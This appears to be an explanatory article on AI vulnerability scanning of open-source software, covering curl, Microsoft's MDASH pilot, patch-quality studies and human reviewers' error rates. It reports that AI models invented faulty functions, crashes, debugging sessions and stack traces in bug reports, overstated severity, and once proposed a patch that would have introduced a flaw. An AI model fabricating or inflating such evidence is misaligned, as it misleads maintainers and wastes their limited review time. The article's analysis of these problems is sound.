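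The value of $d$ can be low for reasons unrelated to the flaw. The project may need hardware or services that the test environment lacks, or the flaw may depend on a setting that is off by default, as in the WordPress plugin Responsive Lightbox. The agent may also fail to find the right input. None of the 22 findings in Guava, a Java library, had runtime evidence. Wu and colleagues treat findings they could not exercise as unverified.

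Many flaws also leave no visible trace. A program may continue normally after reading a forbidden file, running an injected command or rebuilding an object from untrusted data. Encryption still runs if it reuses a number that the scheme allows only once. Even a memory error may go unnoticed without a sanitizer. To detect such flaws, a test must specify what should not happen.

The missing check in the order page is an example. The page loads, the database query succeeds and nothing crashes. A useful test would create two customers, sign in as one and fail if the page returned the other's orders. A model can write that test in seconds, but only if it has information that the orders are meant to be private. For the public register of museum loans, the same kind of test would report a flaw that doesn't exist.

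## What do human reviewers still have to do?

People still have to supply facts that are not in the code, such as whether a customer's orders are private. They also decide which attackers a program has to withstand, whether a bug is a security flaw, which reports describe the same defect and whether a fix is good enough to release. Models now help with most of these tasks, but they have also multiplied the number of reports. Some projects that used to be burdened by reports of invented flaws now struggle to keep up with reports of real bugs.

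### Saying what the program is for

A *threat model* describes who might attack a program, what those attackers control and what the program has to protect. A wrong threat model causes false alarms even if the language model reads the code well. In the Ethereum study, half of the false alarms that the researchers traced came from treating a trusted component as untrusted. Someone who runs the software could have corrected that assumption in a sentence.

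Language models can draft a threat model, as they do in GitHub Security Lab's workflow and in Microsoft's scanning system MDASH, which works from past changes to the code. But according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*, experts use plugins to supply knowledge about Windows that the models lack, such as the kernel's locking rules.

One plugin is for CLFS, a Windows component that handles log files. To trigger a flaw there, a test often needs a log file that passes a series of validity checks, so the plugin describes the layout of these files and the order of the checks. MDASH found 96% of 28 known CLFS flaws from a five-year period, and Microsoft partly credits the plugin. Experts can reuse such a plugin in later scans, which probably takes them far less time than reading every finding.

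Sometimes nobody has written down what a program is meant to do. Users can combine the options of curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, in an almost unlimited number of ways, and the documentation doesn't clearly cover all of them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes that models try strange combinations and report whatever unexpected behaviour they find. Often no real application would use the combination, or the problem would appear every time and a programmer would notice it at once. To decide whether such behaviour is a flaw, a reviewer has to know how people use curl.

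### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

In November 2026, GitHub and its parent company Microsoft published the results of a pilot that used MDASH on six open-source projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. Wolf and Cochran (2026) write in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked, private reports. The table shows who did each step, according to the Taiwanese news report *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026).

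| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Scan the code | Microsoft's MAI Cyber model |
| Remove duplicate reports | GitHub Security Lab |
| Confirm each flaw by hand and work out a fix | Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab |
| Repair the program and release the new version | The projects' maintainers |

By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes.

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than 5% of the raw findings became reports. The model's precision may have been much higher, because several findings can describe the same flaw and some real bugs may not deserve a private report. The 55 fixes are also a poor measure of how many reports were correct, since the maintainers may not have reached the others yet.

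The researchers spent about two days per project on manual checks. Each project received 16 or 17 reports on average, so the checks took roughly one person-hour per report if one researcher did them, or seven if the whole team worked both days. The researchers presumably spent some of that time on findings they rejected.

The maintainers' comments were positive. An ImageMagick maintainer said that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to understand a security report before starting on a fix, and that the checked reports made this much more efficient. A Netty maintainer said that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck, and that repairs depend on the maintainers' limited time. However, all six projects had received money from a GitHub fund for open-source security, and two comments are too few to establish how much time the pilot saved.

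The pilot relied on people for work that MDASH can in principle do automatically. Microsoft said in May that some of MDASH's agents argue for and against each finding, others merge duplicates, and others try to trigger the flaw. MDASH found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted in a private test driver, with no false alarms. But Microsoft did not publish a false-positive rate for real code or say how many candidates it had started with to arrive at 16 new Windows vulnerabilities, as iTnews noted in *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs*. The later use of seven human checkers suggests that the two companies did not want to send unchecked findings to outside projects.

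### Invented reports and the end of curl's bounty

Stenberg has documented how curl's rewards for vulnerability reports attracted people who asked a model for a vulnerability and submitted its answer unchecked. Curl began paying the rewards in 2019, and by July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one of the unchecked reports, in which the model had invented the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session that supposedly showed it.

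In *Death by a thousand slops* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of the year's submissions were "AI slop" of this kind. By early July, only about 5% of all the year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Punishing the senders had little effect because anyone with a bad reputation on HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, could open a new account. On 1 February 2026, curl ended the rewards and left HackerOne.

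It returned to the platform in March, still without offering rewards. By April, according to daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), invented reports were no longer a problem. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had risen to 15% or 16%, and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Almost all showed signs of AI use.

Better models and harnesses are probably the main cause of the improvement. Ending the rewards removed a reason to send bad reports, but that can't explain the similar change at other projects. In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from more than twenty projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirmed the trend. Catanzaro (2026), in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, describes the same improvement at GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux.

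Catanzaro says that most AI-generated reports are now pretty good, but that many exaggerate the severity of a problem and some include a fabricated stack trace (the list of function calls that led to a crash). He blames inexperienced people who copy a model's output without understanding it. A competent person who read the report before sending it would catch most of these problems.

### When a real bug is not a vulnerability

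The curl project asked to join Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software, and in November 2026 it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from the service at once. Stenberg (2026) reports how the maintainers classified them in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

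The precision is 91% if every real problem counts, but 11% if only vulnerabilities count. The higher figure is close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, which also counts bugs that maintainers will probably never fix. Readers therefore need to know what reviewers confirmed before comparing such rates.

The scanner had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity and one as medium, which the maintainers lowered to low. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so they might have confirmed more of these findings a few months earlier.

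Ordinary bugs were less common in the other reports that curl received, making up about 43% of vulnerability reports on average earlier in 2026. Combined with the confirmation rate from April, this suggests that about four in ten reports described neither a vulnerability nor a bug, though the two figures may cover different periods. These remaining reports may include duplicates and misreadings of the documentation as well as invented flaws.

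Findings from professionals still need this judgement. In June, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl, presumably with OpenAI's models. The engineer listed 22 issues, and the curl team had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability at that point.

The label matters because an ordinary bug needs a fix, while a vulnerability also needs a CVE entry and a public advisory, and everyone who uses the software has to consider whether to update. If curl refused to register a genuine but minor vulnerability, somebody could appeal and have another organisation register it.

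Over 90% of the security reports curl received in the last few years were quickly recognisable as less than high severity. Since 26 October, curl has required people to submit such reports in public so that more volunteers can check the assessments and fixes. This gives attackers slightly more time to use a flaw before users have the repaired version, but Stenberg accepts that risk for minor flaws because the team could no longer handle all the reports alone.

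Public reports may also reduce duplicates. Several people often run similar tools on the same project, and they can't see what the others have reported privately. A scanner can merge its own findings, but only someone with access to the whole queue can match reports from different people.

### How many hours a report takes

Stenberg estimated that every report to curl in 2025 occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. He writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that the team takes from a few hours to several days to reach a verdict, because its members ask the reporter questions and try to reproduce the problem.

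When 5% of reports were genuine, the team had to assess 20 reports for each vulnerability, which took 30 to 240 hours. At 15%, it would need to assess about seven, which would take 10 to 80 hours if the time per report stayed the same. The total workload still rose because there were more reports. The time saved per vulnerability is probably smaller than this estimate suggests, since Stenberg says that higher-quality reports take longer to assess. A reviewer can quickly check that a function doesn't exist, but may need a day to refute a detailed argument about a real one.

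The load has since grown further. In one week of October 2026, curl received about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If each took as long to assess as in 2025, they would require 15 to 120 hours of work per day. The security team had seven members in September 2025, and most of them do not work on curl full time.

Companies face the same imbalance. In his slides, Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. A model scanned an application of 1.8 million lines for $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If a person spent 30 minutes on every finding, the review would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan. Removing duplicates first or testing findings automatically could reduce that cost considerably.

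Verbose reports add to reviewers' work. Stenberg and Catanzaro both complain that models write far too much, regardless of how complex the problem is. Some critics want people to rewrite AI-generated reports before sending them. Catanzaro opposes this because a scan of a GNOME project can easily find 100 security bugs, and rewriting the reports would take months. He expects many reporters would give up or publish the flaws elsewhere.

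### Whether a model's fix is good enough

At curl, confirming a flaw is often the slow part, and the fix is usually quick once the team understands the problem. Many of the Anthropic reports included a suggested patch. A few were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to analyse the report and write the fix. Of the 41 real problems, 11 still had no fix two weeks after the reports arrived.

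Researchers disagree about how often models can repair a vulnerability completely. Wheeler describes the dispute in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. The dispute began with a 2026 study by 1Password, a password manager company, of complex vulnerabilities whose fixes required substantial changes across several files, functions or paths through the code. Models removed the vulnerability without materially changing the program's behaviour in 26.0% of cases. In 53.9% of cases on average, the vulnerability remained, the patch introduced a new one, or both. Most of the remaining patches presumably removed the vulnerability but changed something else that mattered.

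Keith Hoodlet, who co-wrote the study, explained its design in the podcast episode *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026). The researchers chose six vulnerabilities with an average severity of about 9 out of 10, because defenders would want to fix such flaws quickly. All six were less than two months old, so a model was unlikely to have seen the official fix during training. These are good precautions, but results from six vulnerabilities may not apply to others.

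Trail of Bits replied in September that the study had handicapped the models. Some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or prohibited testing, and the researchers had used only the default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits also calculated that 86% of the patches (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the attack that came with the vulnerability. This figure excludes cases in which the agent appeared to have used the project's official fix. Trail of Bits itself warned that 86% greatly overstates the share of complete repairs.

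The SQL injection in the order page shows why. Suppose the supplied attack uses `' OR '1'='1` as the customer's name. All the patches in the table below block this attack.

| Patch | Other SQL injections | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Reject names that contain `'1'='1` | `' OR 'a'='a` still works | Unaffected |
| Reject every quotation mark | Blocked | A customer called O'Brien can't see any orders |
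| Always return an error | Blocked | Nobody can see any orders |
| Use a parameterised query | Blocked | Unaffected |

All four patches would pass a test that uses the supplied attack, but only the last is a complete repair and would meet 1Password's standard.

The 86% is therefore an upper limit on the share of those patches that were complete repairs. The 26% is based on the right standard, but wrong instructions and a ban on testing probably lowered it. Neither figure measures how often a well-instructed agent repairs a complex vulnerability.

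Wheeler also reports results from PatchBench, a set of 213 tasks based on vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, some simpler than those in the 1Password study. Its designers took steps against memorised fixes. They also checked that each patch removed the vulnerability in general, beyond the example input, and that the program still worked. AI systems succeeded about half the time. The best agent solved 59% of the tasks, and 67 tasks were not solved by any agent. On these tasks, a maintainer who accepted all of the best agent's patches unread would accept a faulty one about 40% of the time.

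Having a model write a complex patch may not save much work either. The 1Password researchers argue that a reviewer who understands the program well enough to approve such a patch could usually have written a correct one. This argument is weaker for simple flaws, because a reviewer can often quickly check a repair that changes one line or a few adjacent ones. Wheeler notes that models are especially good at such repairs. So it makes sense to accept a model's help with small fixes and to be much more careful with patches that span several files.

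Models can also help check the repairs. Whenever curl publishes a set of fixes, researchers use their models to look for gaps in them or the same mistake elsewhere. One reason for curl's new policy is to have researchers do this before the release.

### How often reviewers are wrong

Human reviewers sometimes accept false warnings and dismiss real bugs, so their review does not guarantee precision. As a rough measure, the counts published in the BugLens study imply that the people who had reviewed the same kernel warnings earlier had a recall of 83% and a precision of about 44%. Human reviewers had also dismissed a real error among the driver warnings that Evident analysed.

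Experts also disagree with one another. In the Mjolnir study of security-chip firmware, experts who labelled the same finding agreed only 51% of the time. If two experts labelled each finding and each finding had one correct label, at least about a quarter of the labels were wrong. Some of the disagreement may instead reflect different standards, which is as much of a problem for a team that wants consistent verdicts.

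Even one person's verdict can change quickly. On a Friday in April 2026, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next curl release, then decided that it was just a bug, as he described in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). The reversal shows that an experienced maintainer can find it hard to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, though one case can't establish how often reviewers are wrong.

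The effect of such mistakes depends on how many findings are real. Suppose 16 of 100 reports describe real vulnerabilities, and a reviewer accepts 90% of those and 10% of the others. The reviewer accepts about 14 correct reports and 8 false ones, so precision rises from 16% to 63%. If a second reviewer with the same error rates checks the accepted reports, about 13 correct reports and 1 false one remain, and precision rises to about 94%.

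This is a good reason to have several people assess a report, as curl does. But the calculation holds only if the reviewers make independent mistakes. If both rely on the same convincing but wrong explanation, the second review adds much less. The second reviewer should therefore look at the code before reading the model's argument or the first reviewer's verdict.

Tired reviewers probably make more mistakes. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that maintainers of large projects named burnout as their top concern in a Linux Foundation survey. Stenberg writes that all of curl's key maintainers feel overloaded. Neither source measures how much this strain affects the accuracy of reviews.

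Reviewers may also trust a tool too much, and this risk may grow as the tool improves. In the batch from Anthropic's scanner, 41 of 45 findings pointed to a real problem, so a reviewer could easily have got used to accepting them. But for one finding, curl's code was already correct, and the suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability described in the report.

A team can measure both risks by adding a few known false reports and known vulnerabilities to its review queue. If reviewers accept more of the false reports late in the day, or after many correct ones in a row, the team should shorten the sessions or add another check. The test takes some review time, but without it the team won't know the error rate of the step it relies on most.

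### Will people still be needed?

The strongest argument that this work will shrink is that parts of it have already shrunk quickly. The curl project went from receiving many invented reports to almost none within a year. Peter Stöckli of GitHub Security Lab says that newer models need fewer instructions for an audit. Catanzaro argues that nobody can maintain high-quality software in 2026 without AI vulnerability scanning, although a year earlier he would not have trusted a model to do better than a person.

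Progress has been quick on tasks with an objective test of success. In the CyberGym benchmark, an agent has to produce an input that triggers a known vulnerability. Models' scores on it have more than quadrupled since the start of 2025. According to Microsoft, MDASH used generally available models to succeed on 88% of the 1,507 tasks by May 2026.

In that test, the agent received the vulnerable code and a description of the flaw, so it didn't have to discover that the flaw existed or decide whether it mattered. The result is good evidence that models will need less human help to prove a suspected flaw when a crash or sanitizer report can confirm it. It is much weaker evidence that a model can decide whether a visitor should be able to see someone's orders, or whether a strange combination of curl options deserves a CVE entry.

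People will also do less of the checking themselves because of the volume of findings. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing has verified at least 129,000 software flaws. Half an hour of human review for each would take 64,500 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work for one person. The total does not show how many candidates turned out to be false, so it can't be used to calculate precision. In early November, most of the candidates on Anthropic's public dashboard were still waiting for outside review.

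Repairs also lag behind. Trail of Bits' *Issues found* tracks 2,036 potential bugs in 70 open-source code bases, and maintainers have merged fixes for 466, or 23%. Another 213 have a proposed fix that is waiting for a decision. The total includes reports that maintainers closed after assessing them, so the share of real bugs with a fix is probably higher.

In a paper for the Association for Computing Machinery's Technology Policy Council, six authors accept that the quality of AI-generated code may improve, but say that a person will still have to assess the added volume, as Zorz reported in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026). That is true of projects where only trusted people may approve changes, but those people make the rules and could let a model approve small fixes if its record were good enough.

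The disagreement is mostly about whether a model can learn the judgements that maintainers make now. Curl's maintainers rate severity using published guidelines and often compare a new flaw with recent ones. A model could use the same material. A simple test would be to give it the guidelines and past decisions, have it rate new reports, and compare its ratings with those of maintainers who haven't seen the model's. If it agreed with the maintainers as often as they agree with each other, it could take over most of the sorting.

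A model would still need someone to tell it when the standard for a vulnerability changes. When the curl project decided that improbable problems no longer count as vulnerabilities, its old decisions became a misleading guide. The change was a choice about how to use the maintainers' time and which risks to accept on behalf of curl's users. Stenberg pointed out in *ignore the slop* (2026) that some of the maintainers also sell support for curl and have a contractual duty to deliver secure releases. They can let a model do more of the checking, but they remain responsible to those customers if it misses a flaw.
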